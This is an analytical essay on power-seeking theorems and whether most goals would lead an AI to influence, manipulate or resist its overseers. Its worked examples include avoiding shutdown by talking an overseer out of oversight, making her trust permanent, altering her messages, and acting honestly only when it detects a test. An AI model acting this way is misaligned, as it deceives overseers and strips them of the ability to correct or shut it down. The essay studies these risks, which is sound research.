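For language models, Turner's test can produce ofer's tree again. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) follows earlier work in defining the state as the problem followed by all the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has produced so far. Each new token is added to the end, so the state itself records the AI's actions. If the number of tokens is fixed, an answer that begins with flattery has as many possible continuations as one that begins with criticism. Most goals over finished answers therefore don't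 favour flattery, and any incentive to flatter would have to come from the specific goal.

ofer and Turner discussed a similar case, a sales chatbot whose state is the text of its conversation with a customer. If the chatbot can go on writing after the customer has closed the window, POWER is the same everywhere, and Turner agreed that nothing is then useful for most goals. ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer and gain control over resources. Turner answered that a particular goal, such as earning the most money, might favour this, but most goals over the text wouldn't, because nothing that happens in the world affects the chatbot's ability to produce text. If the conversation ends when the customer leaves, however, the number of possible conversations depends on her, as it did on the overseer who could shut the AI down. Most goals over finished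 conversations would then favour messages that keep her talking.

Hidden mental states create a further problem. Two overseers may have said the same things so far but react differently to the next message because one of them is suspicious. What the AI sees next then depends on more than its current input, so Turner's condition fails. The usual fix is to define the state as the whole history of what the AI has seen and done, but that is a log again. Another is to define the state as the AI's probabilities for each possible mental state, but these can take infinitely many values, and the theorems for MDPs require finitely many states. Turner's reply therefore shows that modellers can't choose the states arbitrarily, but it doesn't provide a count of mental states to use in the theorems.

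### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the way states are counted to challenge the result about shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' two-room example, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. Once there, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so most goals favour going there. For instance, if Dreamland has 96 states and each room has two, a patient agent would choose Dreamland for at least 96% of goals without ties.

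Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger they describe. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a large network of states can replace the shutdown state without much effect on what the agent does, then we could never infer much from shutdown being a single state.

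The result can be reversed in the same way for the overseer who remembers everything and shuts the AI down after step five unless influenced. Suppose the AI can leave her one of 100 farewell notes just before shutdown. There are now $16\times100=1{,}600$ histories without influence and still 512 with it, so 76% of goals favour leaving her alone and accepting shutdown. It is hard to believe that a choice of farewell notes would make an AI accept shutdown. But if the notes are too similar to count separately, most of the 512 histories may be too, since they differ only in how the AI did its job.

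Whether mental states are too much alike in this way depends on which ones are being compared. A state of Dreamland has no effects outside Dreamland, but a person acts on what she wants and believes. Whether the overseer likes jazz may make no difference to anything else the AI cares about, while whether she trusts it may affect what it can do. Suppose that only three of her twenty attitudes affect the rest of the world, and that the AI's goal does not depend on the other seventeen. The million mental states then reduce to eight kinds. If the 1,000 uses for her resources all differ, and the eight kinds of mental state lead to eight different results, removing her serves over 99% of goals better, whereas under the earlier count keeping her served 99.9% better.

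Suppose the AI still cares a little about the other seventeen attitudes, so that any two mental states that differ only in those attitudes differ in reward by at most 0.01. Being able to choose among them then gains the AI at most 0.01 in reward. A large number of similar outcomes can decide a close choice, but it can't outweigh a substantial loss of reward.

So most of the million mental states seem to be like the sheep in Dreamland. The exceptions are those that affect what the overseer does, and any others whose differences are important to the AI's goal. How mental states should be divided therefore depends on which goals the AI might have. Thorstad separately doubts that an AI could easily have had the rearranged goals that the theorems count.

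## Are the goals being counted ones that an AI could plausibly have?

Rearranged goals look much stranger when states include people's minds. Suppose a model records whether an overseer trusts the AI, whether she wants to keep overseeing it and whether she likes jazz. These three yes-or-no attitudes give eight possible mental states. (The overseer examples here are invented, and apply the published results to new cases.) An AI could conceivably have the goal of being trusted, which rewards the four states in which she trusts it. But the orbit of this goal contains 70 goals, one for every way of choosing four states out of eight, and only six of them depend on a single attitude. One of the others rewards the states in which she trusts the AI and likes jazz, and those in which she doesn't trust it and wants to keep overseeing it.

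With twenty attitudes, the number of goals in the orbit has more than 315,000 digits, and forty of those goals depend on a single attitude. Nearly all the rest can't be described more simply than by listing the mental states they reward. All the goals count equally, so a claim that most goals favour influence can rest almost entirely on goals that reward an arbitrary pattern of someone's opinions.

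### Values that someone could easily have had

Thorstad calls facts about rearranged goals "motivationally inert" because we can't directly infer from them how an AI will behave. He suggests that the counting argument is really about luck. An AI that prefers shutdown would be lucky to have that preference if slightly different training could easily have given it one of the rearranged goals, most of which favour avoiding shutdown. The theorems don't show whether training could easily have done this, because they don't model how an agent gets its goals.

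Thorstad doubts it, and uses himself as an example. When he could either help an old lady cross the street or rob her, he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had the goal that swaps these values, even with different parents and upbringing. If he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values would make a crime the best option. Yet a longer list of possible crimes hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent AI would likewise need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

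The example shows that a count of goals gives no probability without some account of where goals come from, but not that the account would be reassuring. Thorstad's upbringing presumably taught him not to commit robbery, whereas an AI may face choices unlike anything in its training. He also relies on language models' grasp of morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But an AI could explain why something is wrong and still do it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that nobody should assume a superintelligent AI would lack either.

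The 2024 paper also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make, but the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* accepts that working out how likely an AI is to take risks for power would require well-motivated assumptions about how its goals arise. But it adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

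Thorstad also asks how much power an AI would pursue. Most people seek some power, such as a monthly salary, but very few seek permanent control over humanity, partly because most find the idea unappealing. The argument for existential risk requires that AIs would seek such control, and a result about keeping options open doesn't establish that they would.

The same gap exists for influence. An AI might word a report to please its overseer without wanting to decide what she will want for the rest of her life. In the adviser example, nine in ten goals favoured complete and permanent control of her desires, but the AI's only other option was to leave her alone.

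### Rewards for features

Turner later conceded that practical objectives don't allow most rearrangements. Designers reward things they can observe, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns that a football-playing AI scores. They are unlikely to specify a goal that gives one state a high reward and another a low one with no simple rule behind the difference. He responded by changing what the permutations rearrange. Suppose a goal is a weighted sum of features of the state:

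$$R(s)=\alpha_1 f_1(s)+\alpha_2 f_2(s)+\dots+\alpha_k f_k(s).$$

One can then swap the weights $\alpha_i$ and leave the features alone.

In Turner and Tadepalli's Montezuma's Revenge example, swapping the weights of the key and the sword can make an agent that stayed in the first room leave to get the sword. A designer could specify the swapped goal as easily as the original, so the complaint about arbitrary patterns doesn't apply to it.

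Turner and Tadepalli's result depends heavily on their assumption that every item has a positive weight. An agent that leaves the room can finish with both a sword and a key, which are worth more than a key alone under any positive weights. An agent that always found the best inventory would therefore leave the room, whichever item was worth more. If all the weights were negative, the best inventory would be empty, and swapping the weights between items would never give the agent a reason to leave.

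To apply this to an overseer, suppose an AI's goal gives different positive weights to four features, and the AI can work to raise only one of them. It chooses the feature with the highest weight. Let the features be factory output, stored energy, the number of machines and the overseer's approval. Each has the highest weight in six of the 24 rearrangements of the weights, so one goal in four favours changing her attitudes. If the features are instead factory output and her approval, trust and gratitude, three goals in four favour changing them. The AI's abilities and the overseer's character are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of features.

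Turner's own examples are just as sensitive to how goals are defined. In one small gridworld, he could guarantee only that at least half of the goals over individual states favour the side with more options. When the goals depended on the shape that marks each state, the guaranteed share rose to two thirds. But if goals depend only on whether an agent is dead or alive, odds of a thousand to one in favour of survival can fall to even.

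A list of features is at least less arbitrary than a list of mental states, because designers have to write down what they reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that grades its work. Neither feature is a person's attitude, so swapping their weights can't produce a goal that rewards changing someone's mind for its own sake.

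Changing the overseer's mind could still be useful as a means to something else. In the factory example with one attitude on the list, suppose she would forbid the AI to raise two of the other three features unless it first persuaded her, which it could do without giving anything up. Goals that give either of those features the highest weight then favour influence too, so the share of goals that favour it rises from one in four to three in four.

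An AI also needn't learn the goal that its designers wrote down. Turner and Tadepalli mention Turner's argument that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner now considers it a mistake to treat reward functions as the goals of trained systems.

### Goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues' theory covers optimal policies, and they left its extension to learned policies to future work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took up part of this task in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent some goal, and define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching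 the coin and reaching the end were both compatible goals. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is a random draw from this set. They argue that one can freely rearrange the rewards of states the agent never visited in training, because this doesn't change the rewards it received. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires a goal to stay within the permitted set after its rewards are swapped, and goals rearranged in this way do.

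The agent then finds itself in a new state where one of its actions shuts it down. In this version, shutdown pays its reward only once, whereas the agent can collect some other rewards repeatedly. For a state $x$ that the agent can keep revisiting, the expected number of discounted visits is

$$V_x=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1(s_t=x)\right].$$

If $V_x$ is above 1 and shutdown is optimal, shutdown must have a higher reward than $x$, since otherwise the agent would do better by revisiting $x$. Swapping the two rewards therefore makes revisiting $x$ better than shutting down. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

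The number $n$ depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the agent can stay forever in any of three states, which take one, two and three steps to reach. The nearest state counts toward $n$ at any positive discount rate $\gamma$, the next only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5, and the furthest only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. The guaranteed share is then two thirds at $\gamma=0.55$ and three quarters at $\gamma=0.7$.

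Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions: a randomly drawn goal, a patient agent, finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a new state from which the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. If negative rewards were allowed, every state could have a reward of −1, and shutdown would be best under every rearrangement because it stops the losses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as moving the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training. But Krakovna and Kramar's agent also acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned, so their result depends on both.

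### Overseers unlike any in training

Suppose the AI never talked an overseer out of overseeing it during training. After deployment, an overseer decides to shut the AI down for good, and the AI can stop her only by talking her out of overseeing it. If it succeeds, it can settle into any of nine lasting states, none of which it visited in training. Under Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions, at least nine in ten training-compatible goals favour talking her out of oversight. Training doesn't lower this share, because it did not constrain the rewards of the new states.

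The result changes if the overseer doesn't plan to shut the AI down and leaving her alone means continuing the work it did in training. The AI can then reach a state from its training, which violates the last assumption. Suppose training has fixed the reward for this work at $r$. We can still rearrange the rewards of the nine new states, but the highest of them stays the same. So, apart from ties, either every goal in an orbit favours talking her out of oversight or none does, and counting rearrangements can't produce a majority of the usual kind.

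The answer then depends on how large the new rewards are. If they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a patient AI talks her out of oversight with probability $1-r^9$, which is 61% when $r=0.9$ and 9% when $r=0.99$. An AI that values its ordinary work highly enough is therefore unlikely to interfere with her, but the risk grows with the number of new states it could bring about.

The AI might also have had the chance to talk her out of oversight during training and not taken it. An agent with a goal that ranks the resulting states above ordinary work would have taken the chance, so that goal would seem not to fit the AI's behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar rearrange the rewards of unseen states freely, but this seems to need a condition they don't list, which is that the agent couldn't have reached those states during training.

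Good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of good goals if the AI expected its overseer to catch bad behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that AIs with misaligned goals would behave as people prefer for as long as they expected supervisors to penalise anything else, and that the high reward they earned would reinforce those goals. If so, training could favour goals that lead to power-seeking, even if goals are not drawn at random.

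Whether persuading an overseer leads to new states also depends on which features the AI's goal includes. If a state includes what the overseer wants, and she has changed her mind for good, every later state is new. But an AI that has learned to care only about completed tasks would value the same task equally before and after she changed her mind, so its training would already have determined the rewards of these supposedly new states.

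### Which goals training produces

Recent experiments support the assumption that trained agents can have something like a goal, but not the assumption that the goal is drawn at random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve agents learned to find one object, and another 96 then learned to find a second. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had shapes or a colour that no agent had seen in training.

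Researchers tested whether an agent's choices were coherent by scoring each object based on the agent's choices between some of the pairs, then using the scores to predict its choices between the rest. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although nothing in training required this consistency.

A random draw would also give consistent preferences, but it wouldn't favour any particular ones. If an agent has only learned to find a red cross, its training doesn't determine whether it will prefer a black cross or a red ring, so a uniform draw would make either preference equally likely. But Brown and Young found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Agents trained in two stages also kept values from the first stage after a second stage that didn't involve those values, and reversing the order could significantly change what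 an agent ended up valuing.

These were small networks in mazes without people. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in a language model. The correct answer to every training question was option A, so the model could earn the reward by choosing either the correct answer or the first position, and it learned to choose by position. By analogy, if good work always won an overseer's approval in training, an AI might learn to value either the work or the approval. Many arbitrary patterns of the overseer's attitudes would also fit the training, but these experiments give no reason to expect an AI to learn to value one of them.

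*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three families of motives that could do equally well in training. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or want training to select them. "Schemers" want influence to help them reach some long-term goal. "Kludges" are patchworks of motives that together earn a high reward. They might include a motive to flatter the user, for example (*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, 2026). Because all three lead to the same behaviour in training, the reward alone can't determine which one an AI will have.

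The number of possible goals is one of several considerations that might decide the outcome. It favours schemers, since almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme. But a schemer has to work out each time how good behaviour serves its goal, so training that rewards fast reasoning may favour the other two. Habits from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate text, also matter.

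Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. A fitness-seeking AI could easily come to care about someone's attitudes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that if developers tend to deploy the AIs they speak well of, an AI that seeks their praise will also tend to get itself deployed. Such an AI would have a reason to influence what the developers think of it. That incentive would be specific to its goal, and anyone who knew how the developers chose which AIs to deploy could predict it without counting rearranged goals.

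## What if people respond unpredictably, change their minds back or expect manipulation?

In most of the examples so far, the AI could see its overseer's mental state, pick a new one for her and rely on her staying in it. People are less convenient than that. An argument may fail to persuade them, or persuade them only for a week. They may say things they don't mean, and they may be on their guard because they know what kind of AI they are dealing with. (The overseers below are fictional, and the calculations apply published results to them.)

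### Persuasion that sometimes fails

In the adviser example, leaving the overseer alone kept her in mental state $m_0$ for good, while influence could settle her in any of $m_1$ to $m_9$. If each attempt at influence works only 70% of the time and otherwise leaves her in $m_0$, the probabilities of $m_0$ and $m_1$ are (1, 0) when the adviser leaves her alone and (0.3, 0.7) when it tries for $m_1$. Relabelling the states only reorders the numbers in a list, so it can't turn one of these lists into the other. Neither set of outcomes therefore contains a copy of the other, and Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues leave sets of outcomes that are only "almost similar" to future work.

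This doesn't mean that the AI would leave her alone. Trying for $m_1$ is better whenever

$$0.3\,R(m_0)+0.7\,R(m_1)>R(m_0),$$

which simplifies to $R(m_1)>R(m_0)$. The chance of success cancels out, so nine goals in ten still favour influence, and they would do so even if persuasion worked 1% of the time. For an optimal AI, the general theorem of Turner and Tadepalli still guarantees the ratio of nine to one, because it requires only that each swap of rewards reverses the AI's choice.

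Other decision procedures can lose the tendency altogether. Suppose a satisficer accepts any option worth at least 0.8, and its goal gives one of the ten mental states a reward of 1 and the rest 0. If the rewarded state is $m_0$, the satisficer leaves her alone. If the rewarded state is any of the other nine, the best attempt to influence her is worth only 0.7, so no option is acceptable. One goal in ten favours leaving her alone and none favours influence, whereas nine would favour influence if persuasion were reliable.

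A failed attempt might also turn the overseer permanently hostile. In that case, if all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, influence is better for 78% of goals. In general the share is $0.5+0.4p$, where $p$ is the chance of success. But this is an average over goals, and the advantage of influence no longer holds in every orbit. For example, a goal might give every lasting mental state a reward of 1 except for one state, which gets 0. Influence is better if the state with reward 0 is $m_0$, leaving her alone is better if it is hostility, and in the other nine cases the AI is indifferent.

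One way to make the theorems apply again is to let the AI keep the option of leaving her alone after it becomes her adviser. The adviser's outcomes then include everything that was available before, so no relabelling is necessary and it doesn't matter how irregular the lotteries are. A patient AI loses nothing by becoming her adviser, whatever its goal. This gives it a reason to gain access to her, but not necessarily a reason to use that access. With the risk of hostility, the adviser would still leave her as she is under 22% of uniformly drawn goals.

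The other way is to recognise that leaving someone alone also has an uncertain outcome. Suppose that the overseer, left to herself, has a 70% chance of settling into $m_0$ and a 30% chance of becoming hostile, and that each attempt to influence her has a 70% chance of reaching its target and a 30% chance of making her hostile. Swapping $m_0$ with $m_1$ now turns the lottery from leaving her alone into the lottery from steering her towards $m_1$. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove their results for lotteries over any finite list of outcomes, which needn't be states of an MDP. They say that a set $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ swaps that each turn $A$ into a part of $B$ and leave the parts produced by the other swaps unchanged. Here there are nine such swaps, so the ratio of at least nine to one holds again for every procedure that depends only on expected utilities,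 including the satisficer.

The probabilities have to match exactly. If she has a 69% chance of settling into $m_0$ when left alone, instead of 70%, the set no longer contains any copies. But with uniformly distributed rewards, about nine goals in ten still favour influence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that some pairs of options have no general ranking, but a failure to match often means only that the proof doesn't cover the case.

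### Changes that the AI can undo

When an AI can move its overseer back and forth between two mental states, being in one rather than the other hardly affects its POWER. Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues covers any two states $s$ and $s'$ that the agent can reach from each other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

$$\big|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\big|\le(c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

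With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.99, the two positions differ in POWER by at most 0.01, because an agent in the worse position can move to the better one. It loses at most one step's reward, which has a weight of $1-\gamma$ in POWER.

The same reasoning applies to changes that take longer to undo. If the AI needs $k$ steps to get back, the limit for rewards between 0 and 1 becomes $1-\gamma^k$. At the same discount rate, an AI that needs thirty steps to regain a person's trust could lose up to 0.26 of POWER, so a slow repair can matter almost as much as a permanent loss.

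An AI may change people's minds even when its POWER is the same in every mental state. Suppose it can move the overseer between any of ten mental states in one step, or keep her where she is. With uniform rewards, its POWER is $10/11\approx0.91$ in all ten. But if she starts in $m_0$, then for nine in ten goals the AI changes her mind at once, because another mental state has a higher reward. Proposition 5.5 limits how much more the AI can do after a change, but an AI may want the change for its own sake.

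Large differences in POWER must come from steps that the AI can't quickly undo, such as losing access to the overseer. If she permanently stops listening while in $m_0$, the AI's POWER falls from 0.91 to 0.5. Permanently fixing her in $m_4$ would reduce its POWER by the same amount. The AI therefore generally gains no options by making her views permanent, unless its access to her depends on the view it fixes.

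For example, suppose that while the overseer trusts the AI, it can bring about any of ten outcomes and switch between them freely. Each day there is a 1% chance that she loses her trust and shuts the AI down for good. The AI could prevent this by making her trust permanent. With independent uniform rewards for the ten outcomes and for shutdown, its POWER is as follows:

| Discount rate | Largest possible difference for a change it can undo in one step | POWER if she may lose trust | POWER if her trust is permanent |
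|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

As the AI becomes more patient, reversible changes matter less to its POWER and the permanence of her trust matters more. If the AI gives up nothing by making her trust permanent, doing so is better for ten goals in eleven, namely all those that rank at least one of the ten outcomes above shutdown. People's tendency to change their minds back therefore doesn't protect them from a patient AI that can stop them from doing so, and it gives the AI a reason to try.

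An AI might secure an overseer's permanent trust by being reliable, so such trust isn't necessarily misplaced. But the overseer could no longer withdraw it if the AI stopped deserving it.

### Minds that the AI can't see

An AI that talks to its overseer observes what she says, but not what she wants or believes. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state. We can turn a POMDP into an ordinary MDP by replacing the hidden state with the agent's belief state, which is the probability the agent gives to each possible hidden state. The agent knows its own belief state, so nothing in the new model is hidden.

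But there are usually infinitely many belief states. Suppose an overseer either trusts the AI or suspects it, and the AI initially considers these equally likely. Each day she sends a friendly reply with probability 0.8 if she trusts it and 0.4 if she suspects it. By Bayes' rule, each friendly reply doubles the odds that she trusts it, and each unfriendly one divides them by three. After $a$ friendly and $b$ unfriendly replies, the odds are $2^a/3^b$. Each combination of $a$ and $b$ gives different odds, so the AI has infinitely many possible belief states even though the overseer has only two mental states.

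So the theorems for MDPs, which need finitely many states, don't cover the new model. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. Infinitely many belief states are also a problem, even with only two hidden states, because the theorem counts rearrangements of a finite list, and "at least nine times as many" means little when both numbers are infinite. Another problem arises if rewards depend on her real mental state. A belief state that gives a probability of 2/3 to trust is then worth two thirds of the reward for trust plus one third of the reward for suspicion. Swapping its value with another belief state's would usually produce a set of values that matches no goal.

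A better approach is to swap the rewards of the hidden states and treat each strategy as a lottery over those states. If the conversation lasts a fixed number of days, there are finitely many strategies, and the results for lotteries apply wherever the lotteries match. An unsigned note, *POMDP definition*, does this for a problem with nine states and shows that the tendency to seek POWER can persist even when the agent observes nothing, if the problem is symmetrical enough.

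With a real overseer, hidden mental states tend to break the symmetry. An argument that persuades a cautious person may annoy a proud one. Suppose the AI has a different argument for each type and thinks the overseer is equally likely to be either. Whichever argument it tries will work half the time, but if it could first identify her type by asking a few questions, it would always succeed. If asking uses no resources, it never leaves the AI worse off, because the AI can ignore the answers. In the adviser example, asking would help under the same nine goals in ten that favour influence. An AI that can't see what its overseer thinks therefore has a convergent incentive to find out.

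Hidden states also make it less realistic to assume that an AI acts optimally. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a proof that planning in POMDPs with an infinite horizon is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every such problem. Planning with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Results for retargetable procedures are therefore more useful here than results for optimal policies.

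Much of the difficulty disappears if the reward depends on what the AI observes. In one analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli base the reward on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. For each goal that favours staying, the number that favour leaving is at least the ratio of possible outside screens to inside screens, rounded down.

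An overseer's final statement can serve as the screen. Suppose honest work can lead her to any of four statements, and influence can lead her to any of twenty others. If the AI can reliably bring about each statement, at least five goals favour influence for each one that favours honest work. This requires no model of her mind, because two mental states that lead to the same statement get the same reward.

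But the conclusion is now about control over what she says. The AI could get the words "I approve" by persuading her, frightening her or altering her message in transit. If altering the message always works and persuasion works 70% of the time, an AI that cares only about getting words she wouldn't otherwise have written will alter the message. An AI whose goal depended on what she actually wants would gain nothing by doing so. Replacing hidden mental states with observed statements therefore makes the theorem easier to apply, but it weakens the argument that most goals give an AI reason to control what overseers want.

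### Overseers who know what the AI would do

People often respond to what they expect an AI to do, not only to what it has done. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. If a trial has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which to expect, the results may well favour careful driving. But once everyone knows these cars always drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them, so the cars' journeys take longer and some of the gain in safety disappears.

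In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so this can't happen. Bell and colleagues define a more general model, a Newcomblike decision process, in which transitions and rewards also depend on the policy $\pi$:

$$s'\sim T(s,a,\pi).$$

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts whether you will take one box or both, and fills the first box only if they expect you to leave the second. In Bell and colleagues' version, for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But a policy of always taking one box earns 10, compared with 5 for always taking both.

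An ordinary MDP is enough to model some cautious overseers. If an overseer shuts the AI down after catching it in a lie, she is responding to an action, and an MDP can represent shutdown as a risk of lying. It can also represent suspicion that grows out of the AI's past behaviour, as long as the state includes that suspicion. The MDP fails when her expectations depend on the AI's policy itself, for instance because she has tested copies of the AI. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) studies environments of this kind, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

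Work on people's beliefs about AI behaviour shows how easily a model can cross this line. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped it and gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré represent such a belief as a list of features that the person thinks are present, and the feedback as

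$$G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon(o)(\omega)\,R_\Omega(\omega),$$

where $\epsilon(o)(\omega)$ is how strongly the person believes feature $\omega$ is present after observation $o$, and $R_\Omega(\omega)$ is how much they value it. If a developer knows $\epsilon$, they can credit the praise to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

In this formula, the belief depends only on the observation, which an MDP can accommodate. But Lang and Forré allow the evaluator to form her belief by Bayes' rule, starting from a distribution over what the AI might have done. If she knew the AI's policy, she would use the distribution that the policy produces. Suppose a grasp and a near miss look identical on video, and she values a grasp at 1 and a near miss at 0. If the policy grasps the ball nine times out of ten, she scores the video 0.9. If it grasps the ball one time in ten, she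 scores the same video 0.1, even when the hand did grasp the ball. So the consequences of a single action depend on what the AI does in general.

An overseer can use the same kind of knowledge to deter manipulation. Suppose she tests a copy of the AI in a situation that it can't tell from the real one. If the copy manipulates her, she notices nine times out of ten and shuts the AI down before it starts work. For one particular goal, honest work is worth 0.8, successful manipulation 1 and shutdown 0:

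| How often the policy manipulates | Chance of shutdown | Value of honesty on this occasion | Value of manipulation on this occasion | Average value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Half the time | 45% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Always | 90% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Manipulation is better than honesty in every row of the table, but the best policy is never to manipulate. Which of these facts matters depends on how the AI chooses its actions. Bell and colleagues consider agents that learn a value for each action and eventually take only the actions with the highest values. If such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", which means that every action it takes is best given that the policy is already in place. In the table, only constant manipulation is ratifiable. The agent would therefore either never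 settle on a policy or end up with 0.10 instead of the 0.80 it could have had by never manipulating.

An agent that compared whole policies would choose honesty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly and implements an agent for small problems of this kind.

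For such an agent, the counting argument works in a different form. The swap in the proof needs the same environment for every goal, but here different goals lead to different policies, which the overseer treats differently. However, each complete policy leads to the same lottery over outcomes whatever the agent's goal, so the results for lotteries can apply here if the agent chooses between policies by expected utility. Suppose the test never fails and honest policies can reach any of four outcomes. Every manipulative policy then leads to shutdown, so at least four goals in five favour honesty (leaving ties aside). The counting argument therefore predicts restraint when the overseer can foresee manipulation, even though it predicts influence over a naive overseer.

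Some manipulation can remain worthwhile if the overseer reacts more mildly. Suppose she never shuts the AI down but checks its messages as often as its policy manipulates. Manipulation is worth 1 if she doesn't check and 0 if she does, and honesty is still worth 0.8. She never checks an AI that is always honest, so it would gain more by manipulating, but if it always manipulates, she always checks and it would gain more by being honest.

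*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) calls a policy "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment that it produces. Neither constant honesty nor constant manipulation is stable here. If developers repeatedly retrained the AI to be optimal against the overseer's latest habits, it would alternate between the two. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) notes that a stable deterministic policy may not exist when the environment can respond in any way.

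If the AI can choose randomly between honesty and manipulation, the stable policy is to manipulate 20% of the time, since both options are then worth 0.8. But if the AI takes into account that more manipulation leads to more checks, its best policy is to manipulate only 10% of the time, which is worth 0.81. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for finding stable policies when better ones exist. In this example, the policy that is better for the AI also involves less manipulation.

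All of these overseers know the AI's real policy. But a policy assigns an action to each state, so an AI that can tell when it is being tested can be honest in the test and manipulative outside it. Its honesty in the test then leads the overseer to expect honesty elsewhere. An ordinary MDP can represent this change, because the AI's actions caused the change in the overseer's beliefs. If passing the test keeps more outcomes open than failing it, most goals favour passing, including many that favour manipulating the overseer afterwards.

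## What if the AI's own goal depends on the preferences it can influence?

The power-seeking theorems assume that nothing an AI does can change its goal, and Tarsney likewise assumes that an agent's utilities stay the same. An AI built to satisfy people's preferences fits this assumption badly, because influencing people changes what counts as success. So does an AI whose overseer can rewrite its goal, because what it will pursue tomorrow depends on what she wants today. (The tutor and the warehouse AI below are invented, as are their numbers.)

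### Satisfying preferences by changing them

Suppose an AI tutor has ten steps to spend with a student who wants to learn Spanish. She values each lesson at 0.6, so ten lessons total 6.0. The tutor could instead use the first step to get her hooked on an easy word game. That step scores 0, but she then values each round of the game at 1, so the other nine steps total 9.0. A tutor that maximises her total satisfaction, scored at each step by her preferences at the time, will steer her towards the game. It would do so even with only three steps, since two rounds of the game (2.0) beat three lessons (1.8).

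Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases as "Dynamic Reward MDPs". These add to the world state $s$ a parameter $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action $a$ can change both:

$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

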